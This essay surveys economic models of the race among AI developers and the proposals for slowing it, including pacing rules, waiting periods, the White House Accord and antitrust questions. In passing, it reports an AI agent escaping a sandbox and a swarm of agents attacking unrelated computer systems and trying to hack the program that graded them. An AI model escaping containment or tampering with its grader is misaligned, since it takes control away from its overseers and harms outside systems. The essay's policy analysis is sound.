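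An upper limit sounds reassuring, but it can be very high. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms divide a growing market according to how advanced they are, and a number $\gamma$ measures how strongly customers favour the better system. The limit is

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\frac{\beta+\gamma/2}{\lambda_0},$$

where $\beta$ is the growth of the whole market as technology improves, $\lambda_0$ is the danger at the start and $\kappa$ is how fast the danger grows. Take $\beta=0.3$, $\lambda_0=0.2$ and $\kappa=0.4$. If the firms always split the market equally ($\gamma=0$), both stop at a technology level of 1.0, having run a 22% chance of disaster along the way. If $\gamma=1$, they stop somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5, and the chance of disaster is between 44% and 78%. Nobody in this example is deceived or reckless. The fight over market share alone makes disaster two to three and a half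 times as likely.

Slow news that a rival has stopped is one of two things that can push the firms past the upper limit. A firm that stops loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the news is too slow, neither firm wants to stop first, and racing until disaster becomes a stable outcome. If it is fast enough, the firms do stop, but on average they overshoot the limit by an amount roughly proportional to the delay. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, endless racing becomes stable for this reason only if news takes at least fifteen times as long to arrive as the disaster usually does. Slow news doesn't look like the main obstacle in that example, because a safe, shared market is worth more than eight times as much to each firm as an endless race.

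Doubt about whether a rival would ever stop does more damage. In the same example, with news taking two units of time on average, every possible outcome is a race to disaster if each firm gives its rival less than about a 9% chance of being willing to stop. Between 9% and 17%, the firms might stop together or might never stop. Above 17%, stopping first becomes worthwhile. At 50%, two willing firms have at most about a 4% chance of racing forever. These thresholds are encouragingly low, but they would be higher for firms with less to gain from a safe market.

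Faster monitoring can also make firms less likely to stop when trust is low. It helps a firm that stops first, because the rival learns of it sooner. But a firm also loses less by continuing until it has proof that the other has stopped, and if both firms do that, neither stops. In the example, firms that give each other about an 8% chance of being willing to stop can stop together when news is slow. They can't when news gets faster, and they regain a way out of the race only when it gets several times faster still. An embedded evaluator who reports quickly would therefore work best alongside something that makes each company's willingness to stop believable, such as a legal duty.

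The hopeful results depend on the assumptions that firms stop permanently and that the danger ends when both have stopped. If a developer can quietly restart six months later, its decision to stop gives its rival much weaker evidence. Fudenberg and Koh leave restarting to later work.

### Racing toward a loss

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the worst possible result has a value of 0, so a race can never leave a team worse off than if nobody had built anything. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) allows for races that do leave firms worse off. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at or beyond human level, and divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Each firm puts a larger share into speed when there are more firms in the market. Beyond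 a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Racing despite the risk of catastrophe can be rational for a firm. A catastrophe would hit the firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win, Dziuda argues in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works.

As an invented example, suppose two firms are racing to build an AI system that has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. The winner gains 1 if there is no disaster, and the loser gains nothing. A disaster would set each firm back by 1, whoever caused it. Winning the race is then worth $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$ on average, and losing it is worth $-0.6$. Both firms would be better off if nobody built the system, yet each would rather win than lose. A chief executive could therefore sincerely ask for regulation while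 spending billions to get there first, and Bueno de Mesquita suggests reading some companies' calls for rules this way.

The result assumes that staying out of the race gives no protection and that somebody else will go ahead anyway. Under these assumptions, a greater danger may not even slow the race down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which firms deploy as early as possible at an expected loss, and this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Fudenberg and Koh find, by contrast, that when firms can see each other stop, a higher risk of disaster makes them stop sooner. The difference seems to be whether a developer can end the danger by stopping. A frightening test result gives a developer reason to stop if it thinks its rival would follow, but may only make it hurry if it thinks the rival would carry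 on regardless.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, in their model, giving each firm more money or computing power always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on danger reverses at the critical market size. When there are few competitors, extra resources can make the result safer because firms spend some of them on safety, so limiting computing power might do harm. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. The model also shows that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and carefully, its rivals have less reason to hurry.

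Following the advice to reduce the number of firms may not make the race safer. In an earlier model, Polborn (2025), one of the same three economists, found that additional players make a race less reckless. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and the most reckless one determines how far everyone can go. Armstrong and colleagues also found a case in which extra teams help. Merging five companies into three could therefore do good or harm, depending on details nobody has measured, and it would do little about a reckless company that stayed outside the merger.

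### Why competition can also delay a release

In all of these models, the dangerous act is building the system. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) instead examines the decision to release it. Two firms each have a product that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its product now, or spend a period testing it privately, which gives imperfect evidence of its safety, and then decide whether to release it. Early release wins a larger share of the market. It also reveals to everyone whether the product is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe product.

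The larger market share that comes with arriving first tempts firms to release too early. The temptation grows if the two products are built on similar methods, because then they are more likely to both be safe, and a firm gains more from having arrived first when its rival's product is also safe. There can also be two stable outcomes, one in which both firms wait and one in which both rush because each expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call the second outcome a race driven by "fear of missing out".

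But when firms use similar methods, each can also learn about its own product by watching what happens to its rival's. If private testing is poor, each firm may prefer to let the other release first, so one or both hold back. For a given first-mover advantage, how competition distorts the timing of releases depends on how likely the products are to be unsafe. Firms rush when the risk is low and wait for each other when it is somewhat higher. When the risk is very high, no firm releases early, with or without competition.

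Choi and colleagues call the waiting "insufficient entry", but they are comparing it with what would maximize the two firms' joint profit. They find that when the harm to society is large enough, the best outcome is generally for neither firm to release early, in which case the public has no reason to regret a delay.

This result depends largely on developers being able to withdraw a faulty product. They can take a chatbot that gives bad medical advice off the market, and competitors can learn from the episode. If a mistake can't be undone, rivals can't learn much from it, so waiting for someone else to go first offers little protection against the disasters in the other models.

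Their remedy begins with liability, the share of the harm that a firm has to pay for. For a single firm, private and public interests match when

$$\frac{\text{harm to others}}{\text{the firm's liability}} = \frac{\text{benefit to consumers}}{\text{the firm's profit}}.$$

A firm should pay for the same share of the harm as it receives of the benefit, so if consumers gain twice as much as the firm does, it should pay for a third. A firm that paid for all the harm but received only a third of the benefit would be too cautious. With two firms, liability alone isn't enough, because the larger share for the first mover still tempts them to rush. Governments may have few ways to shrink that advantage, and Choi and colleagues think this can justify direct rules such as the EU's AI Act.

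### When a race leaves safety intact

Under the formula $\Delta/e$, a leader can be completely safe and still win if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. A bigger lead or a smaller loss from coming second can meet this condition.

Large leads protect safety less reliably than the formula suggests. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states use risky technologies before learning to make them safe, finds that a laggard holds back until it catches up if it isn't very capable or the rivalry is moderate. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a related model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. In an intense rivalry, a competitor that is far behind may see a dangerous shortcut as its only chance.

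Lowering enmity looks more promising, and it doesn't require anyone to like each other. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, take the model of Armstrong and colleagues and let the teams promise in advance to donate a share $\tau$ of any enormous profits to good causes. If $d$ measures how much a team dislikes seeing the money go to those causes, on the same scale as enmity, then the promise reduces effective enmity to

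$$e' = e\,\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau d}.$$

In the earlier example, the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1. If $d$ is 0.4 and the teams promise half of the prize, effective enmity falls to 0.625 and the leader's safety rises from 0.3 to 0.48. Complete safety would require promising about 80%. Bova and colleagues find that firms often gain by joining such an agreement, especially when the race is dangerous, because giving up part of the prize can be worthwhile if the prize would otherwise probably be lost. In their design, the promise takes effect only if every competitor signs. The weak point is that the winner might by then be powerful enough to ignore the contract.

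Customers can protect safety too, if they pay for it. Suppose each unit of safety wins back a fraction $v$ of the speed it costs, through extra sales that a company can spend on research. The score becomes $c-(1-v)s$, and the same reasoning as before gives the leader safety of

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e(1-v)},$$

up to 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, customers who pay back half the cost double the leader's safety to 0.6. If they pay back all of it, even equal rivals have no reason to cut. None of these models measures how much speed a real company gains by skimping on safety, although *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* does try to estimate the size of the whole effect.

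A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* raised a similar objection to the original model, that developers will have to be safe in at least some respects for their products to work in the real world. That is true of faults that customers notice. A business will drop a model that deletes its files, so developers lose money if they ignore the problem. But a business won't pay extra to prevent dangers that it can't see or that would mostly fall on other people, so the pressure to cut safety work is likely to remain strongest for those dangers.

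## The case for rules that bind every developer

Suppose every frontier developer would slow down if its rivals did. No developer can arrange that alone, but a common rule would let them all slow down without any of them falling behind. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

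A company that says "we would slow down if the others did" might prefer slowing down together to anything else, even getting ahead while its rivals wait. In that case, it only needs proof that they are waiting. Or it might prefer slowing down together to racing together, but like getting ahead best of all. Proof does little good then, because a company that knows its rivals are waiting also knows it can beat them. Such a company will keep to a limit only if breaking it would leave the company worse off, which is why supporters of this view want a law and not just a promise.

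### Why a racing company refuses to wait

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models companies that gain by getting ahead. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among capability research, safety work and serving customers. Gan fixes the safety share at 5% and lets each company choose how much computing power to use for capability research.

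A company that cuts its research from 50% to 25% stretches the takeoff period only from 18 months to 22, because its computing power still doubles every six months. The extra months help because safety knowledge accumulates. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety work cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two thirds. But the extra months also do some harm, because people live with dangerous systems for longer.

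The danger adds up over the takeoff period to a total $H$, and the chance of catastrophe is $P = 1-e^{-H}$. Lowering $H$ by 0.01 therefore makes a safe outcome about 1% more likely. Let $V$ be how much $H$ would fall if every company took one more month.

Now consider one of three equal companies deciding whether to take that month. They compete for a prize, such as leadership of the market, that makes up half of everything they have at stake ($\pi = 0.5$). Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by $e^{\kappa}$. Gan sets $\kappa$ at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. Starting level, a single month adds about 1.7 percentage points to the company's chance of winning, and this makes its stake worth 2.5% more. Arriving a month sooner is worth another 0.25% ($r$), because companies value money now above money later. So waiting costs the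 company 2.75% of its stake. In return $H$ falls by only a third of $V$, because the other two companies haven't slowed down. With $N$ companies, each accepts the delay only if

$$\frac{V}{N} \ge r + \frac{\kappa(N-1)\pi}{N}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

Gan calls the right-hand side the company's "hurdle", which is 8.3% a month with these numbers. Impatience contributes 0.25 percentage points, the hazard externality 0.5 and the contest for the prize 7.5. A racing company would refuse to delay by a month even if a month's delay by everyone would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25% to 27%.

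Under a common rule, the companies all arrive together, so none of them loses any chance of the prize by waiting. Whoever sets the rule also counts the whole reduction in danger rather than a third of it. The hurdle therefore falls to $r$, or 0.25% a month, about one thirty-third of what it was.

### How much the rule achieves

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
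|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company slows down alone | 0.06% for that company, 35% for its rivals | About 20 months for the rivals | 57% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The rule in the last row comes close to banning capability research. AI still reaches the end of the takeoff period because computing power keeps doubling. After 69 months there is about 2,900 times as much computing power, and 0.06% of that is over three times what a racing company used for research at the start. If a shortage of chips or electricity slowed this growth, the same rule would delay AI much longer. A government might also refuse to wait nearly six years. If it will accept only one extra year, the best common rule still leaves almost an even chance of catastrophe.

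If only one company adopts the 0.06% share, it achieves 27% of the reduction that the common rule would. Its rivals slow down somewhat, since each now has one serious competitor instead of two, but by Gan's formula for arrival dates they finish only about two months later. Most of the benefit comes from assuming that each company's system carries a third of the danger, so a company that nearly stops removes nearly a third of it. If all the danger came from the most advanced system, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and the rivals reacted in the same way, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 71%.

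A promise to adopt the common pace wouldn't last in this model. Once everyone had slowed down, another month of delay would be worth only 0.25%, far below the 8.3% a company needs, so each would gain by speeding up again. Two other changes would also lower the chance of catastrophe. It would fall to 12% with no rule at all if arriving early didn't affect who won the prize, and to 33% if the companies still competed for the prize but each had to count all the danger from its own research.

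These numbers describe a scenario, not estimates of the real risk. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, and chooses $\kappa$ so that racing companies spend half their computing power on research. The 8.3% hurdle follows largely from that choice, so it isn't independent evidence that the prize drives the real race.

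Gan also tries a starting risk of 25%. The common rule then lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the baseline. The racing company's hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, about seven times the common rule's. The rule allows twelve times as much research as in the baseline, and the takeoff period lasts about four years. On average across Gan's two ways of separating their effects, the hazard externality now explains more of the gap between racing and the common rule than the prize does. If the starting risk is below about 12%, companies would use more than half their computing power for research even with no prize for speed, because the danger would be too small to hold them back. So the case for a common rule still holds at a much lower estimate of the danger, but years of delay become harder to justify.

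### What developers have asked for

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposes three steps. First, frontier developers would admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic has committed to doing this without waiting for others. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states, including China. Amodei doesn't insist on this order, but the evaluators matter to the other steps because a company can't trust its rivals to keep a limit that no outsider can check.

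Amodei gives two reasons for acting now. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with its task and tried to hack the program that was grading it. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

His November essay turns this into five principles for US legislation, which Stanton sets out:

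1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and they report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test frontier models for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use that puts the public at unacceptable risk.
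3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

These go beyond Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In Gan's model, the framework's central disclosure and evaluation duties do not change any company's incentive to hurry. The speed limit and the pacing rule regulate speed directly.

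The speed limit could be the 60- to 90-day wait before a new model helps develop the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself. If the takeoff period involves five generations of models, the four waits between them would add 8 to 12 months at most, roughly the delay in Gan's 12-month case. They would add less if researchers kept working on the next model without the new one's help.

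OpenAI's proposal would limit how capable AI may become compared with people. A developer could pass each threshold only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. This addresses the safety margin more directly than a waiting period does, because developers can't pass a threshold until the methods for making the system safe are ready. But somebody has to judge whether they are ready. Constantin notes that the proposal leaves open where the first limit would lie, who would check, and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

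OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Perplexity is easy to calculate and hard to dispute. However, a developer can train a model to be much better at carrying out tasks without making it much better at predicting text, and so could evade a legal limit based on perplexity alone.

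VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed something less definite, the British prime minister's call for a global pact under which humans always control AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, said in the same week that there was "no path forward without regulation". All of these people agree that voluntary caution isn't enough, but they haven't agreed on a rule. A limit on the rate of progress, a limit on capability and a principle of human control would bind companies in very different ways.

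### What the companies have signed

The commitment the companies have made is much weaker. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team makes sure that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds. An independent auditor checks the controls, and an independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers.

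This is a reasonable way to run a dangerous business, and it might have caught some of the incidents in which models broke into outside systems. But the accord has no penalties, sets no limit on the speed of development, and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. The text notes that governments may eventually turn the measures into law.

In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from hurrying. Audits could still reduce the danger by leading companies to do more safety work. If every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further, but the companies respond to the lower danger by increasing capability research from 50% to 75%. Under a common rule, the same safety share gives a 4% chance of catastrophe.

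A drop of 21 points is still slightly more than one company achieves by nearly stopping its research, but nothing in the accord requires a fivefold increase in safety work. The model may also overestimate how far companies would speed up in response. In this case they leave no computing power for customers, which they can do only because Gan gives them no income from customers during the takeoff period. The model also leaves out the benefit of an auditor finding a particular fault before it causes harm. Turning the four layers into law would make them harder to ignore, but each company would still choose its own speed.

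### Would anyone use the extra time well?

Amodei rejected a pause in 2023 because he thought the models of that time were too simple for useful safety research. He compares studying them to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

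Gan's model isn't evidence for this, because the usefulness of time is one of its inputs. If safety work taught researchers nothing, a month of delay would only mean another month of living with dangerous systems, and even a common rule wouldn't slow anyone down. Gan sets the rate of learning so that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The same pause cuts it from 86% to 60% if researchers learn a quarter more slowly, and from 63% to 25% if they learn a quarter faster. All three are large reductions, but nobody has measured which rate is closest to the truth.

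The model also assumes that researchers learn as much in a month at the start of the takeoff period as near its end. Amodei's bacteria comparison implies that they learn less at the start. If he is right, the best time to slow down is when AI models are capable enough to be worth studying but not yet capable enough to do enormous damage. A rule that nearly stopped research at the beginning, like the 0.06% rule, would cause most of its delay while researchers had only the least informative models to study.

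A company might also waste the time meant for safety work, or use it to prepare the next round of capability research. Embedded evaluators could report that, and Amodei wants them to confirm that companies spend long enough on their safeguards. A 90-day wait ends whether or not anyone did the safety work. Under a threshold like OpenAI's, a company that wastes the time can't move ahead, so it has a reason to do the work.

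### Do the leading companies want to shut out smaller ones?

Established companies sometimes support regulation because they can afford to comply and newcomers can't. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks argues that a big company that sells only one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but that these costs would be ruinous for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

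Supporters usually reply that the rules would apply only at the frontier. Amodei has repeatedly said that regulation should exempt smaller companies that don't work on frontier models, according to Lawfare. This limit answers most of Sacks's complaint about custom models, provided that lawmakers draw the line properly and keep it up to date. But it would leave out smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, which worry some safety advocates.

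The cost argument applies much less to limits on speed. A limit on model capability holds back the leaders first and gives everyone else time to catch up. A limit on how fast each company may improve its own models would instead preserve the current ranking. A legislature that worries about capture should therefore check which kind of limit it is passing.

It is hard to infer the companies' motives from their proposals, because having fewer rivals could serve both profit and safety. In Gan's baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Europe's top competition enforcer says instead that competition reduces the risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. But Gan's figures are for companies with no common rule. If they all keep the same pace, the number of companies doesn't affect the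 danger in the model. So a binding rule removes the safety argument for keeping newcomers out, as long as the newcomers obey it too.

The companies' other requests offer a better test of their motives. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout objects that AI companies have asked for immunity from collusion laws, a regulator of their own and federal rules that override state ones. Together, these would subject the companies to less law than they face now. Amodei's November proposal doesn't fit that description well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and companies that comply to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that only wanted protection would have little reason to ask for either. Mowshowitz strongly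 agrees with him on both points, though he considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and an agreement to delay better AI models looks rather like that. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so that they can slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has doubted that companies are sincere when they ask for more safety regulation and an exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

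A company that wants a common limit might well seek an agreement now and a law later, without contradicting itself. But the suspicion is reasonable, and Gan's model helps explain why. The common rule in the model maximises the companies' joint profits, so a cartel would choose the same rule. In the model, that rule also makes the public much safer. But a cartel would ignore the customers who lose out when better models arrive later, which would make it too slow, and the losses that a catastrophe causes outside the industry, which would make it too fast. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out, which is a good argument for having a government choose the speed.

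Some lawyers think the companies need less protection than they have asked for. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing legal routes leave room for joint safety work, with different degrees of protection and oversight. For example, US law lets the authorities weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting instead of condemning them automatically. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether this ordinary approach is enough for an agreement to slow down development or whether such an agreement needs special protection.

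Industries also often set safety standards together, for example for building materials and electrical products. In *Antitrust and AI’s Threat to Humanity* (The Monopoly Problem, 2026), the competition-law scholar Herbert Hovenkamp cites this practice to argue against relying on courts and existing agencies to deal with dangerous AI after it causes harm. If punishment afterwards worked so well, it would be hard to explain why so many organisations write standards in advance. The comparison supports shared safeguards better than it supports slowing development, because an agreement on how to test wiring doesn't usually delay the next generation of wiring across a whole industry.

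This objection applies far more to private deals than to the legislation that Amodei proposes, because a company that obeys a speed limit set by Congress hasn't agreed on anything with its rivals. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation that Congress passes. If he is right, private agreements may be the only way to set a common limit for a while. Gan notes that even the regular meetings on standards under the White House Accord may raise competition concerns. Companies would face less legal risk if they discussed only safety standards and the pace of research, and not prices or the supply of AI to customers.

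## The view that careful developers should race and stay ahead

Until a common rule exists, a careful developer has to decide whether to compete at the frontier or leave it to less careful companies. Amodei thinks it should compete, because a careful company can raise standards across the field. The Trump administration makes a similar argument about countries, saying that the United States must stay ahead of China and that rules would give away its lead. The argument about companies depends on whether rivals copy good practices, while the one about countries depends on how long a lead lasts and whether anyone uses it to be careful.

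### How a race to the top would work

Amodei believes the size of the risk from AI depends on how developers train, test and guard their systems, so a careful company can make the whole industry safer by joining it. Rivals can adopt the safety methods it publishes. Its reputation attracts good researchers, which gives other companies a reason to match it, and its reports on the dangers of its own models help the public oversee the industry. A company at the frontier also has the strongest models to study.

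Amodei illustrates this with hiring. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of the company's reputation for some responsible practice. He asks candidates who accept a job to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. After a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect.

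This could weaken the pressure to cut safety, as paying customers do in the race model, because better staff help a developer recover some of the speed it loses to precautions. But it only works for practices that recruits can see and care about. An applicant can read a company's published safety policy but can't easily check how thoroughly it tests a model. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about what recruits want.

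Amodei admits that the strategy has a cost. A company in the lead can pull others up with more force, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The safety margin gives a way to compare the two effects. Suppose a careful company's competition brings the first dangerous system forward by $a$ months, while its methods and example bring the safety methods forward by $b$ months. If it is in front, it can also put off building the dangerous system for $h$ months, but for no longer than its lead. Compared with a world without the company, the margin changes by

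$$\Delta M = b + h - a.$$

If $a$ is 6 and $b$ is 4, a company that uses a one-month lead for caution still leaves the margin one month smaller than if the company had never existed. If it uses a three-month lead, the margin is one month larger.

Nobody has measured $a$ or $b$ for a real company. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy. In the mostly critical essay *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) grants that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, but expects it to end up with less than a month of lead to use, which would keep $h$ small. Mowshowitz doubts that $b$ is large because he has a low opinion of Anthropic's standards. He also points out that Amodei says the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. That weakens the case for speeding up the field in order to lead it.

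Amodei denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI first, but CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company plans to do roughly that, by racing to the most capable AI it can control and then pausing to use its lead for safety work. The blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep a similar plan available, in which the careful companies build the dangerous system first, work on its safety and release it only when a careless rival is about to catch up. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander would prefer a global pause. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", a strategy in which people at frontier companies stop building AI and warn the world about it.

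Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander's plan amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalist one. In each, people who believe they are the good side speed up a technology they consider dangerous. This is a difficulty for the plan because several rivals can all believe they are the good side, which gives each a reason to go faster.

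### What Anthropic has given up

In mid-September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had endorsed slowing down, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* complained that none of them had named a model they would delay as a result. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company is using the time to move over 100 employees to safety and security work. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft.

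Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models because its tools for detecting misuse weren't good enough. It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while testing continued, and it has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture employee-like access.

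The 14-day wait, by contrast, is meant to slow the process by which AI improves AI. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. METR found in November that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). But during the wait, researchers still get that help from the previous model, which is only slightly behind.

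That is why the estimated delays are so short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives median estimates from the AI Futures Project's modelling. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's takeoff model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
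|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for the law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

Lifland estimates the effect of the six-week pretraining delay at only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, though he suspects this is slightly too low. His figures are medians of very wide ranges, and all the estimates rely on one group's modelling, so they aren't independent. Still, they are well below the extra year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would add about a third of a year, and a 14-day wait about a tenth.

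If Anthropic waits alone, it may not gain even that much, because 37 days would be enough for a rival to overcome a lead of less than a month.

The pretraining delay looks better as a way to speed up safety work than as a way to slow AI. A hundred people working for six weeks do nearly twelve person-years of work. If much of that work goes into protections that Anthropic would otherwise have built too late, the margin could grow by more than two or three days. Outsiders can't yet tell how much of the work was useful.

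The cost of these measures to the company is also hard to determine. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that it sometimes does the right thing at a cost, sometimes doesn't, and at other times has no choice. The Straits Times takes the gap between the 14 days Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends as a sign of pressure from investors. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Many things could have caused the rise, but investors clearly didn't panic at the news.

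### Is a small first step worth taking?

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait grossly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that Anthropic goes through six more generations of models before it loses the ability to stop its AI. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days of delay, even assuming no progress during them. He had earlier compared developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure, and he wants the car to stop.

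Häggström's moral objection doesn't depend on the number of days. Amodei thinks longer waits are right but won't adopt them without a guarantee that OpenAI and others will do the same. Häggström answers that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or prevent it, whatever others do. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) takes a less absolute position. It leaves open whether it can be moral to build superintelligence more safely than competitors would, but argues that anyone who tries must also do everything they can to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

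Amodei defends the measures as only first steps, meant to demonstrate Anthropic's belief in the five principles he wants in law. He calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen it. A working example makes a rule easier to demand, because other companies will find it harder to tell Congress that a waiting period is impossible after one company has followed it. Regulators can also learn from Anthropic how to define which models the rule covers and which research has to stop. Lifland thinks the wait is too short but sees value in practising the technique.

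However, a small first step can set a low standard. A legislature that wants to avoid a fight may copy what the leading company already does, which would mean 14 days instead of 60. Amodei has tried to guard against this by publishing the longer figure alongside the shorter one. The success of this example will depend on what other developers do next, and it is too soon after the announcement to judge.

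A company could also pause for longer than two weeks without stopping for good. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes a conditional pause in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). One company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. It moves the staff to safety work and products, and resumes training if its rivals don't follow. It can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than defining one for a whole industry.

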